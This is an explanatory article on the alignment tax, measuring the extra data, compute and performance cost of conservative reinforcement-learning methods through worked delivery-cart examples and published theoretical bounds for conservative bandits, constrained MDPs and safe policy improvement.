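# The data and compute cost of conservative learning, measured as an alignment tax

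## What the tax is and how it can be measured

Conservative learning is a family of machine-learning methods that restrict a system while it learns. A conservative method may limit how far the system changes in one step, which actions it may try, or how much it may conclude from a little data. Engineers accept these limits to keep the system from causing harm, or from getting worse, before it has learned its task. The limits usually make learning harder, because a system that may not try a risky action learns little about it, and a system that moves in small steps needs more of them. In AI safety, the alignment tax is the extra data, computing power (compute) or time a developer needs, or the performance it gives up, to build a safer system instead of the best one it could build without the limits. A high tax gives competing companies a reason to drop the safer method.

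### Learning by trial and error

Much of the work on conservative learning is in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes it as the problem of an agent that learns behaviour by trial and error in a changing environment. An agent is any program that takes actions and receives results.

Suppose a motorised cart carries trays of glasses from a storeroom to a kitchen. On each trip it takes either a long corridor or a short ramp, then receives a numerical reward. The corridor always earns 6. The ramp earns 10 if the tray arrives whole and −20 if the cart drops it, which happens one time in ten. The ramp therefore earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, one point more than the corridor, but the cart starts without this information.

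The cart keeps an estimate of what each route earns, say 6 for the corridor and a guess of 5 for the ramp. Its policy, or rule for choosing a route, is to take the one with the higher estimate on nine trips in ten and the other on the tenth. That tenth trip is called exploration. By the cart's estimates, it earns slightly less on average, but it is the only way to find out that the guess was wrong. After every trip, an update moves the estimate for that route a tenth of the way towards the reward just earned.

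Three safe deliveries by the ramp raise its estimate from 5 to 5.5, then 5.95, then 6.36. Because the estimate is now above 6, the cart switches to taking the ramp nine times in ten. Then it drops a tray, the estimate falls to 3.72, and the cart goes back to the corridor. It needs five safe ramp trips in a row to bring the estimate above 6 again, which takes about fifty trips when only one in ten uses the ramp. The cart's choices determine which data it gets, so a mistake in the policy also leaves it with little of the data that would correct the mistake.

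Language models can learn in the same way. The policy is then the model's set of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is a score for the finished answer.

### Small updates, restricted exploration, pessimistic estimates

Three lucky trips raised the cart's ramp share from 10% to 90%. A limit on the size of updates would have let the share rise to perhaps 15% until the cart had made more trips. The limit prevents a sudden collapse in performance after a bad update. It is needed because the cart collected its data under the old policy, and those data are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. Engineers use several versions of this limit. A trust region bounds how far one update may move the policy from the one that produced the data. Clipping, a substitute that takes less compute, ignores the training signal for an action once its probability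 has changed by more than a set ratio. A KL penalty grows as a model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model.

Restricted exploration limits the trials themselves to prevent damage during learning. An engineer might forbid the ramp when the tray is full, or allow at most one dropped tray in twenty trips on average. Because the cart drops a tray on one in ten ramp trips, this cap lets it use the ramp on at most half its trips. The cart then learns about the ramp more slowly. Its best possible average reward also falls from 7 to 6.5, and further learning cannot recover the difference.

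To guard against false confidence, a pessimistic learner subtracts a margin from each estimate and picks the action with the highest lowered estimate. The margin is wide when the learner has little data and narrows as data accumulate. For rewards that range over 30 points, a standard margin after n trips is 30 × √(ln 20 / 2n), or about 36.7/√n, which leaves at most a 5% chance that the true average lies below the lowered estimate. After three safe ramp trips, the plain average is 10 and the lowered estimate is about −11, so the cart stays in the corridor. If the ramp's average then settles at its true value of 7, the lowered estimate passes 6 only after about 1,350 ramp trips, by which time the cart has dropped about 135 trays. Pessimism therefore suits learning from records that someone else has collected. A cart that relied on it while driving, with no exploration, would never take the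 ramp, so the margin would not narrow.

These rules can also apply at different times, either during learning or only to the final policy. A cart that breaks two hundred trays in training can still finish with a policy that respects the cap of one in twenty, which satisfies a guarantee about the final policy but not one about learning. Conversely, a cart that never leaves the corridor is safe on every trip but learns nothing. In a simulator, broken trays do no harm, so the final policy may be all that matters. On a physical robot or a live service, every trial has consequences, so the learner needs to start from a baseline policy, an existing one that is already acceptable. A cap on the average is also weaker than a cap on each trip, because a careful year can offset a bad first week.

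### Lost performance, extra resources and delay

The idea of an alignment tax is older than its name. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a project building an advanced AI safely would need extra code and testing and could not always take the fastest way. He estimated that it would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project that cut every corner. The earliest use of the phrase in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky and spoke of "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

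LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this vocabulary took shape, defines the tax broadly to include developer time, compute and performance. At one extreme, there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, alignment destroys all performance, and developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. For a tax between these extremes, Christiano's account offers two options, which are to make developers willing to accept the tax or to reduce it.

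In language models, researchers have mostly measured the tax as lost performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) tested models on ordinary tasks with and without a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Small models wrote worse Python code with the prompt. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote noticeably better code with it, so for them the tax was negative.

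In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the term "alignment tax" for a drop in test scores. Their model InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human ratings, did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation. They reported compute separately, in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second). Supervised training of the largest model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. The extra training added less than 2% to the compute but made the model worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

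A score difference of this kind depends on the baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This is easy to compute, but a developer with no interest in safety would have spent the same effort improving the model in some other way. A more demanding baseline is an unconstrained comparator, which is the same learner on the same task, without the conservative rule and tuned with equal care.

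*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the alignment tax into a performance tax (the aligned model does worse), a development tax (staff, compute and payments to human raters) and a time-to-deployment tax (the calendar time between the pretrained model and one fit for release). Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, made a rough guess that its development tax was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. The pipeline took about nine months the first time, and about three once the team could reuse data and code. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a parallel division into performance, cost and date. In its example, training a leading AI to have human values might produce a system that performs very well at a fair price but arrives too late.

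Leike also proposed expressing lost performance as extra compute. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference to match the old score, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, for which he gives a tax of 40%. By the same counting it should be 30%, since three of the four answers are extra.

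Training can also convert one of these costs into another. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost scores by mixing some of the original training text back in, but Sun and colleagues note that this uses more compute. Similarly, Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) expresses the capability lost at a fixed level of safety as an amount of training compute. The delay caused by needing extra data or compute depends on how fast the developer can get it.

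### The overhead factor

For learning methods the most useful single number is the overhead factor, k. Choose a level of performance s and a resource, such as trials. Then

k(s) = (resource the conservative learner uses to reach s) ÷ (resource the unconstrained comparator uses to reach s).

A k of 2 means twice the resource, and a k below 1 means a negative tax.

In a hypothetical example, an unconstrained learner scores 100 × n/(n + 20) after n thousand trials, and a conservative learner scores 80 × n/(n + 10). The conservative learner improves faster at first because it wastes fewer trials on disasters, but its restrictions keep its score below 80 no matter how many trials it runs.

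| Target score | Unconstrained (thousand trials) | Conservative (thousand trials) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 13.3 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 70 | 46.7 | 70 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 60 | 150 | 2.5 |
| 78 | 70.9 | 390 | 5.5 |
| 85 | 113.3 | never | undefined |

For the same two learners, caution can reduce the data needed by a third or increase it fivefold, depending on the target score. At a target of 85, k is undefined, and a very large number reported there would only reflect when the experiment stopped. A claim that a method "needs twice the data" therefore means little without the score at which it was measured.

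On a graph of score against trials, k compares the two learners' curves horizontally, at the same score, while a performance tax compares them vertically, at the same number of trials. After 90,000 trials, the unconstrained learner scores 81.8 and the conservative one 72, a performance tax of about 10 points. The unconstrained learner reached 72 after about 51,000 trials, so k is 1.75 at that score. If the conservative learner can never reach the target score, only the performance tax can be reported.

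### What makes a comparison fair

Every learner has settings, such as the step size or the amount of exploration, that engineers choose by trial and error. If a team tries fifty combinations for its new conservative method but runs the comparator on default settings, k partly measures the difference in tuning. Both learners need the same tuning budget, and the total should include the tuning runs. One extra setting to tune can be enough to make a conservative method need more data and compute.

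The two learners also have to reach the same score on the same test. On Lambada, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found a small tax from their sample conversations, but formatting details changed the scores much more. A change of format between two runs could therefore hide a tax of that size or create a false one. Where the task includes a safety limit, the comparison should also give both learners' violation rates, since a method that only partly enforces its limit will appear to have a low tax.

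Failed runs can change k a lot. At a target of 75, the invented unconstrained learner needs 60,000 trials and the conservative one needs 150,000, so k is 2.5. If one unconstrained run in three collapses before reaching 75, while the conservative learner always reaches it, an average over the successful runs still gives 2.5. But an engineer needs one and a half unconstrained attempts, on average, for each success. If a collapsed run uses as many trials as a successful one, the unconstrained learner needs 90,000 trials per success, and k is 1.67.

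Damage can be included in a similar way, but someone has to decide how many trials a breakage is equivalent to. Say the unconstrained learner causes 600 breakages before reaching 75 and the conservative one causes 30. If each breakage counts as 200 trials, the totals are 180,000 and 156,000 trials, and k drops to 0.87. If each counts as 100 trials, k is about 1.3. It is best to report the number of breakages separately, so that readers with different repair costs can calculate k for themselves.

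Each resource has its own k, and the values can differ. A method that needs 1.5 times as many trials, and triples the compute per trial by solving an extra optimisation problem, uses 4.5 times the compute. The count of trials also leaves out some inputs, such as human demonstrations, a simulator, a list of forbidden situations, or a baseline policy built earlier. If the conservative learner starts from a good baseline policy and its comparator starts from scratch, k may well be below 1, and the head start may account for the whole difference.

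### Rules that only steady the training

The tax is harder to measure for limits on update size, because engineers who care only about reward use them too. Large updates can wreck a policy, and doing so repeatedly slows learning. A comparator trained without the limit may therefore collapse, which would make the conservative method's tax appear negative. This would be a real finding about training, but weak evidence that safety carries no tax, because a developer indifferent to safety would have kept the limit anyway.

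Commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah noted that its scheme applies the tax to alignment, meaning whether a system is trying to do what its developers want, and leaves out competence. A rule that only keeps training stable falls under competence. The KL penalty is harder to classify. Sun and colleagues describe it as a way to preserve a model's general abilities during safety training, which would make it a means of lowering the alignment tax, but it can also restrain a model from drifting into behaviour that nobody has checked.

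Varying the strictness of the limit is one way to separate the two effects. A learner might reach its target in 100,000 trials with no limit, 40,000 with a moderate limit, and 90,000 with the strict limit required for safety. The strict limit then has a k of 0.9 relative to no limit and 2.25 relative to the moderate one. Because any competent developer would otherwise choose the moderate limit, only the second figure measures what the developer gives up for safety.

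## Proofs: what a safety constraint adds to the data needed

Some of the evidence on the alignment tax is purely mathematical. Researchers take a simplified learning problem, add a safety rule, and prove how much more data the problem then requires. An upper bound is an amount of data that is always enough for a particular method, and a lower bound is an amount below which no method can always succeed. When the two bounds match, the problem itself requires the extra data, so a better method can't avoid it. Most of these results describe the worst case and leave out constant factors, so they show how the data requirement grows but seldom give the actual amount.

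### Keeping most of the default's reward

The simplest learning problem of this kind is a bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) adds a safety rule. After every round, the learner's total expected reward must be at least a share 1 − α of what the default option would have earned. In the paper's example, a company wants to try new versions of its landing page without ever letting revenue fall more than 10% below what the current page would have brought in, so α is 0.1. The goal is to keep regret small, where regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with choosing the best option every time.

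Their method, Conservative UCB, is a modified version of a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). Each round has four steps.

1. For every option except the default, whose average reward it already knows, the algorithm takes the average reward seen so far and adds and subtracts a margin. After T trials of an option the margin is √(L/T), where L is a logarithmic term that grows very slowly. True averages lie between 0 and 1, so the lower estimate never goes below 0.
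2. The option with the highest upper estimate becomes the candidate. Ordinary UCB would simply play it.
3. The algorithm adds up the lower estimates of everything it has played, plus that of the candidate, and subtracts the total that the rule requires.
4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default.

In the paper's simulations, the default earns an average of 0.5 per round. With α = 0.1, the rule requires 0.45 per round, so each default round adds 0.05 to a reserve. An untried option might earn nothing, and trying it would then use up 0.45 of the reserve. The learner therefore needs nine default rounds before it first tries an unknown option. This number is (1 − α)/α regardless of what the default earns, so a company that could risk only 1% of its revenue (α = 0.01) would have to wait 99 rounds.

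### Why the penalty is added

A single trial gives little information about an option's average reward, because Wu and colleagues allow the noise in one reward to be as large as the range of the averages. In their simulations, one option is better than the default, averaging 0.6, and three are worse, averaging 0.4. For four unknown options and a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, the tighter of the paper's two formulas gives an L of roughly 15 to 18.

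If the observed averages match the true ones, the better option's lower estimate stays at zero for about 48 trials, and each of those trials uses up the reserve from nine default rounds. The estimate then climbs, and the algorithm revalues all the earlier trials at the higher figure. The reserve this option has used peaks at about 29 after 200 trials, which takes about 580 default rounds to cover. By about 790 trials, its lower estimate has passed 0.45 and the option has restored all the reserve it used.

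A worse option's lower estimate never reaches the required 0.45, but UCB stops choosing the option after about 440 trials, when its upper estimate falls below 0.6. Its lower estimate is then 0.2, which is 0.25 short of the requirement, so the option has used about 440 × 0.25 = 110 of the reserve.

Each option can therefore use only a limited amount of reserve, and this limit hardly changes however long the learner runs. In the proof the limit is of order L/Δ₀, where Δ₀ is the gap between the default and the best option. Default rounds refill the reserve by αμ₀ each, where μ₀ is the default's average reward, so one option causes at most about L/(Δ₀αμ₀) default rounds. Each of these gives up Δ₀ in reward, and the Δ₀ cancels. With K unknown options, the total after n rounds is

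regret of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the rule.

A cruder method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the default until the reserve could cover the worst regret UCB might incur over the whole period, then switches to UCB for good. If that worst regret is R, building the reserve takes R/(αμ₀) rounds. Each of these rounds may lose an amount of order one, so the rule multiplies regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. This figure ignores constants and assumes the default is far below the best option. If the default has a mean reward of 0.5 and the best option 0.6, the 20R waiting rounds lose 0.1 each, which adds 2R and brings total regret to 3R.

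### From regret to an overhead factor

To get an overhead factor from regret, one can ask how many rounds a learner needs before its average loss per round falls to a given target. Ordinary UCB's average loss falls as 1/√n, so a method with 20 times the regret needs 400 times the rounds. An added penalty fades faster, as 1/n. For αμ₀ = 0.05, with every constant set to one and L held fixed, the bounds give these values of k:

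| Target average loss per round | Conservative UCB | BudgetFirst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 1.2 | 400 |
| 0.0005 | 1.02 | 400 |

BudgetFirst's k is 9 with the milder factor of 3. Conservative UCB incurs most of its tax in the early rounds, so the tax is proportionally larger for a developer who needs a passable system quickly than for one who trains for a long time.

No method can avoid the added term entirely. Wu and colleagues prove that for any learner that follows the rule, there is a set of average rewards for which regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2. This lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, apart from the logarithmic term.

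For the four unknown options in the simulations and 10,000 rounds, the constraint's term is 1.6 units of reward in the lower bound and about 5,400 in the upper bound. A learner that chose the worst option every time would lose only 2,000. So the theorems establish that the penalty grows in proportion to 1/(αμ₀), but the bounds are too far apart to predict its size. In the simulations, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

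The lower bound holds even for a learner that has to satisfy the rule only at the end of the last round, so permission to break the rule earlier does not reduce the order of the regret in the worst case. It did help in the simulations, where a method with this permission explored and broke the rule in the early rounds, and had low regret.

If the learner could see the reward every option would have given, it could protect the default's reward with essentially no penalty, according to earlier work that Wu and colleagues review. The penalty arises because a bandit learner must play an option to learn about its reward. If an adversary can set the rewards of the unknown options round by round, the penalty of their method rises to order KL²/(αμ₀)², so the 20 becomes 400. They leave open whether a better method exists for that case. If the learner does not know the default's average reward in advance,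 the penalty has a slightly larger constant but the same order.

### Limits on every single round

Conservative UCB can use extra reward from earlier rounds to offset risky choices later. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) study a stricter rule in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*. Every action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected cost must stay below a limit τ in every round. The learner must be given one safe action at the start, because otherwise it could not guarantee that its first choice meets the limit.

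For their main algorithm, regret over T rounds is at most of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T,

where r₀ and c₀ are the reward and cost of the known safe action and d is the number of features that describe an action. Because savings from earlier rounds do not count, the constraint now appears as a multiplier. Take a limit of 0.5 and a safe action with a reward of 0.5. If the safe action costs 0.4, the multiplier is 6. If it costs 0.1, the multiplier is 2.25. Data requirements go up with the square, by factors of 36 and about 5. These figures come from an upper bound with its constants dropped, but they suggest that a developer with a very safe fallback can learn much more cheaply than one whose fallback is barely acceptable.

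An action with an acceptable expected cost can still do harm when its actual cost is higher than expected. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) therefore limits the actual cost. In its model, the learner picks a dose for each patient, and a larger dose raises the benefit, the side effects and the unpredictability of both. A dose of zero is always safe, so the learner does not need to know any other safe action. The learner's regret is of order d√T, as it is for a comparable learner with no safety rule.

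Regret here measures the distance from the best dose that the rule permits, so it leaves out any benefit lost to the rule itself. Suppose a full dose has an expected cost of 0.5, exactly at the limit, with noise of size 0.2. A rule about expected cost allows the full dose. A rule that the actual cost must stay under the limit 99% of the time allows only 45% of the full effect, by the paper's formula. Under the second rule, the patient pays a performance tax of more than half of the benefit.

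### Strict and relaxed limits over many steps

A robot's actions usually affect its later options, unlike choices in a bandit. The standard model for this case is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The learner moves through a series of situations, called states. Each action brings a reward and a cost and leads to a new state with some probability. The learner aims to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost under a limit b.

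Suppose a delivery cart works in episodes of 100 steps and may spend at most 20 of them, on average, in an area where people walk. The slack, written ζ, is this limit minus the average number of steps the cart spends there under its most careful policy. If that average is 10, the slack is 10, and if it is 19, the slack is 1.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove bounds for two versions of the problem. In both, the final policy's reward must come within ε of the best that the limit allows. Relaxed feasibility lets the final policy exceed the cost limit by up to ε as well. Strict feasibility does not let it exceed the limit at all. The numbers of episodes needed are of order

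relaxed: SAH³/ε²

strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Reward and cost each lie between 0 and 1 per step, so each totals at most H over an episode.

The relaxed figure equals the known lower bound for learning with no constraint. The strict figure is H²/ζ² times the relaxed one. For a cart with 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 5, the orders are as follows.

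| Requirement on the final policy | Slack ζ | Episodes (order) | Ratio to no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | – | 4 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| Relaxed limit | any | 4 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| Strict limit | 10 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| Strict limit | 1 | 4 × 10¹² | 10,000 |

These ratios are not quite overhead factors as defined earlier, because each learner aims for the best policy that its own rules permit. If the limit rules out the most rewarding routes, the ratios don't include the lost reward.

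### Where the slack comes in

The ratio H²/ζ² follows from how precisely the learner has to measure cost. The learner has only an estimate of a policy's cost, so to be sure of staying within the limit b, it must aim for a slightly tighter limit, b − Δ, with a margin Δ large enough to cover the error in the estimate.

Tightening the limit by Δ lowers the best achievable reward by at most ΔH/ζ. This is because the tighter limit can be met by following the most careful policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise, and switching to the careful policy loses at most H. To keep the loss within ε/2, Liu and colleagues set the margin Δ to ζε/(2H). In the relaxed version, they can loosen the limit by ε/2 instead.

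For the cart, the relaxed margin is 2.5 steps. The strict margin is 0.25 steps with a slack of 10 and 0.025 steps with a slack of 1. The error of an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so a margin H/ζ times smaller requires H²/ζ² times as many episodes.

A better algorithm would not remove this factor, because Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) had already proved a lower bound of the same order in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They explain the role of slack with a choice between two options. In terms of cost, with H = 100 and ζ = 10, the risky option earns 100 and costs 10 more than the limit, while the safe option earns nothing and costs 10 less than the limit. The best policy picks each option half the time, so it earns 50 on average and has an average cost equal to the limit.

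If the learner overestimates the safe option's cost by 1, it has to choose that option with probability 10/19 and earns only 47.4. If it underestimates the cost, it chooses the safe option too rarely and breaks the limit. With a slack of 1, the two options cost 1 more and 1 less than the limit. Overestimating by 1 then makes the safe option appear to cost exactly the limit, so the learner has to choose it every time and earns nothing. To keep the loss at 2.6, the learner must estimate the cost to within 0.1 instead of 1, which takes a hundred times as much data.

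The full proof builds a family of CMDPs that differ only in a single transition probability. Each has a different best policy, so a learner must sample every combination of state and action many times to be right about all of them. Vaswani and colleagues prove this for a learner with a simulator that it can start in any state. Liu and colleagues extend the result to learners that have to reach each state by acting. Such a learner could also run inside a simulator, so if it needed less data than the lower bound, it would contradict the bound for simulators.

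The difficulty depends on the best allowed policy lying right at the limit, as the coin toss does. If the most rewarding policy overall were well inside the limit, a rough estimate of its cost would be enough, and the constraint would add very little to the data needed.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) finds the same dependence for tasks that run without end, where reward and cost are averages per step. Enforcing the constraint strictly multiplies the data needed by 1/ζ², where ζ is now the slack per step. The cart's slack of 10 over 100 steps is 0.1 per step, which again gives a factor of 100. The paper also proves that this dependence on slack is unavoidable.

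Adding more constraints can increase the data needed. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives upper bounds that grow in proportion to the number of constraints in the relaxed case and to its cube in the strict case. By the strict bound, three constraints would need 27 times as much data as one. The cube may well come from the method of proof, because an older strict bound by Bai and colleagues, which the paper cites, grows only in proportion to the number of constraints, though with an extra factor of H. For H = 100, the older bound is smaller when there are more than ten constraints.

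### Paying in reward instead of data

A developer who needs a strict limit but cannot collect enough episodes for the strict method can use the relaxed method with a limit of b − ε. The final policy may exceed that limit by ε, so it still stays within b. The number of episodes needed is of the same order as without a constraint, but the guarantee on reward is weaker. With H = 100, ζ = 10 and ε = 1, the policy's reward may fall short of the best by as much as εH/ζ + ε = 11. The strict method would guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 but need a hundred times as many episodes.

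A third possibility is to increase the slack, either by using a fallback policy that stays further below the limit or by changing the limit itself. Doubling the slack cuts the strict bound to a quarter. Engineering work on a good fallback could therefore save a lot of data, although these bounds do not include the cost of that work.

### What the theorems take as known

Liu and colleagues and Vaswani and colleagues both assume that the learner knows the reward and cost of every action in every state and has to learn only where each action leads. Having to learn rewards and costs too would not change the leading term, since they are easier to learn than transitions. In practice, the harder problem may be writing down a cost that captures the harm in question, which the theorems assume has already been done.

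Liu and colleagues' algorithm also takes the slack as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner can estimate the slack to within a factor of two from extra samples, of order SAH³/ζ² in the notation used here. For the cart with ε = 5, these extra samples add about 1/400 to the main requirement.

The most serious limitation of these proofs is that they apply only to small tables of states. The bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, S, because the learner treats every state as unrelated to every other. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so a bound proportional to S is useless for a robot with a camera or for a language model. Neural networks cope with such inputs by applying what they learn from one state to similar ones, which the proofs don't cover. The factor of 10,000 is therefore a worst-case order of magnitude for a small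 table and shouldn't be read as a forecast for a modern system. The proofs do give a reason to expect that strict limits with little slack require a lot of data, and tests of constrained algorithms can check this.

### A safe final policy from unsafe learning

Strict feasibility in these theorems applies only to the policy the learner finally returns. During learning, Liu and colleagues' algorithm is nearly the opposite of cautious. Where data are thin, it raises its reward estimate and lowers its cost estimate, which encourages it to visit places it knows little about. Some of the policies it tries along the way may break the limit.

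Even the final guarantee holds only on average. The algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it used in training, and running the mixture means picking one of them at random. If half of the policies exceed the limit by 5 and the other half are below it by 5, the mixture meets the limit exactly.

To keep every training episode within the limit, the learner must start with a known safe policy, as in the bandit with a limit on each round. Liu and colleagues cite an algorithm of this kind by Bura and colleagues. Its regret over N episodes is of order √(S²AH⁶N)/ζ₀, where ζ₀ is the gap between the limit and the known safe policy's cost. The best unconstrained methods achieve regret of order √(SAH³N). Squaring the ratio of the two gives a data factor of SH³/ζ₀². For the cart with a gap of 10, this factor is ten million.

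Most of that figure probably reflects the method of proof. Liu and colleagues trace the excess to a loose step in their analysis, and an unconstrained proof with the same step gives a bound of √(S²AH⁴N). Relative to that bound, the factor is H²/ζ₀², or 100, the same as for a strict limit on the final policy alone. Since all of these are upper bounds, we can't tell from them how much more data it takes to be safe throughout learning than only at the end.

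## Proofs: what a guarantee of improvement adds

A developer who already runs an acceptable policy may want a guarantee that its replacement will be no worse. A cost limit does not provide this, because a policy can stay within the limit and still earn much less reward than the old one. Theorems offer such guarantees both when the learner must produce the new policy from old records in a single update and when it can collect fresh data after each of many small updates. Engineers seldom follow these theorems exactly, because doing so requires so much data or such small steps.

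### Changing only what the records cover

In safe policy improvement, the learner starts with a baseline policy and a record of what happened while it ran. The learner must then produce a policy whose expected total reward is at most d below the baseline's, with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss d is allowed because a finite record isn't enough to prove that two policies are exactly equal.

A plain learner uses the record to estimate where each action leads, then picks the policy that would do best if those estimates were true. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe how this goes wrong. Most baselines take some actions very rarely, so even a large record may hold only one or two examples of them. If those examples turned out well by chance, the plain learner picks a policy that relies on those actions.

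Their method, SPIBB, sets a minimum count N and treats each state as follows.

1. It lists the actions that appear in the record at least N times in that state.
2. It leaves the probability of every other action where the baseline had it.
3. It gives all the remaining probability to the listed action with the highest estimated value.
4. It recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats step 3 until nothing changes.

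Suppose a delivery cart reaches a junction 300 times under its baseline policy. It takes the corridor 180 times, the ramp 117 times and the lift 3 times, and all three lift trips are fast. A plain learner would send every trip by lift. With N = 20, SPIBB keeps the lift at its old share of 1% and gives the other 99% to the corridor or the ramp, whichever has the higher estimated value.

### A hundred million observations for one action

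SPIBB comes with a proof of safe improvement if N is at least

32V²/(d²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest absolute value the total reward can have. The discount factor γ makes each reward count a little less for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, the learner in effect looks about 20 steps ahead.

For a task with 100 states, 4 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and d = δ = 0.1, the first part of the formula is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 78.3, so N is about 100 million. The data must contain an action in a given state that many times before SPIBB may change how often the policy takes it there. A cart that took the same action in the same state once a second would need more than three years to record enough data. An older guarantee, without the option of keeping the baseline's choices, requires only 25 million samples,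 but for each of the 400 combinations of state and action.

The first part is large because the learner needs very precise estimates. An error about where an action leads also distorts the rewards expected over about the next 20 steps. To keep the loss within 0.1, the proof requires the estimated next-state probabilities to differ from the true ones by no more than 0.00125 in total. Halving d would quadruple N.

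Most of the logarithm comes from the term 2^|S|. The proof protects against a wrong estimate for any group of possible next states, and 100 states can form 2¹⁰⁰ groups. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this term by treating each move as a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cart ended up in state 1 and, if not, whether it ended up in state 2. Each question has only two outcomes, so 4 replaces 2^|S|, although the chain adds some artificial states. The logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which is 16.4 in the example, and N falls to about 21 million.

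| States | N in the original proof | N with two outcomes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 33 million |

The chain of questions exists only in the proof, and the learner runs the same algorithm on the same record. So about four-fifths of the original requirement in the example was unrelated to safety. A still tighter version by Wienhöft and colleagues, which has no closed formula, reduces N to roughly 16 million. They still call such counts infeasible in practice, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the data requirement as substantial. All these counts are upper bounds, so they don't show how little data would be enough.

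### Thresholds set by hand

In practice, users pick N themselves. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values between 5 and 20. One of their tasks is a grid of 25 cells where the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. At N = 20 the theorem still applies, but it guarantees only that the new policy will trail the baseline by at most about 126. No policy on this grid can earn less than zero, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any of them.

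SPIBB still worked with N = 20, although the formula would have required 32 million observations. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random records, trained a policy on each and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB was safe even by this measure, and it came close to the best policy when the records were large. The plain learner improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were poor, sometimes even with very large records. If the target is a policy that is rarely worse than the baseline, SPIBB's overhead factor on this grid is below 1.

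Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can reduce the share of a rarely seen action but cannot raise it. This variant has no proof of safe improvement, yet it was safer than the proven version and earned more reward in most of the tests.

Wienhöft and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three simulated tasks, two with 25 states and one with 376. They set N by hand for the original method and calculated the loss d that the theorem guaranteed. They then found the smaller N for which their tighter proofs guaranteed the same d and ran SPIBB again, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In the grid task, the tightest version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as the original method. The plain learner's worst runs fell well below the baseline in all three tasks, at several dataset sizes.

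SPIBB can also need more data than the plain learner to perform as well. When Laroche and colleagues gave it a bad baseline in randomly generated tasks, the plain learner did better with little data and was still safe, because almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB caught up with more data. The plain learner's safety also depends on how the data were collected. When a random policy collected the grid data, the plain learner became safe after 100 trajectories.

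These experiments used simulators, where researchers could run every policy and repeat everything thousands of times. A hospital with a single set of records can't check this way whether 20 observations are enough. Choosing N by hand therefore replaces a proof with a judgement that the new task resembles the simulated ones.

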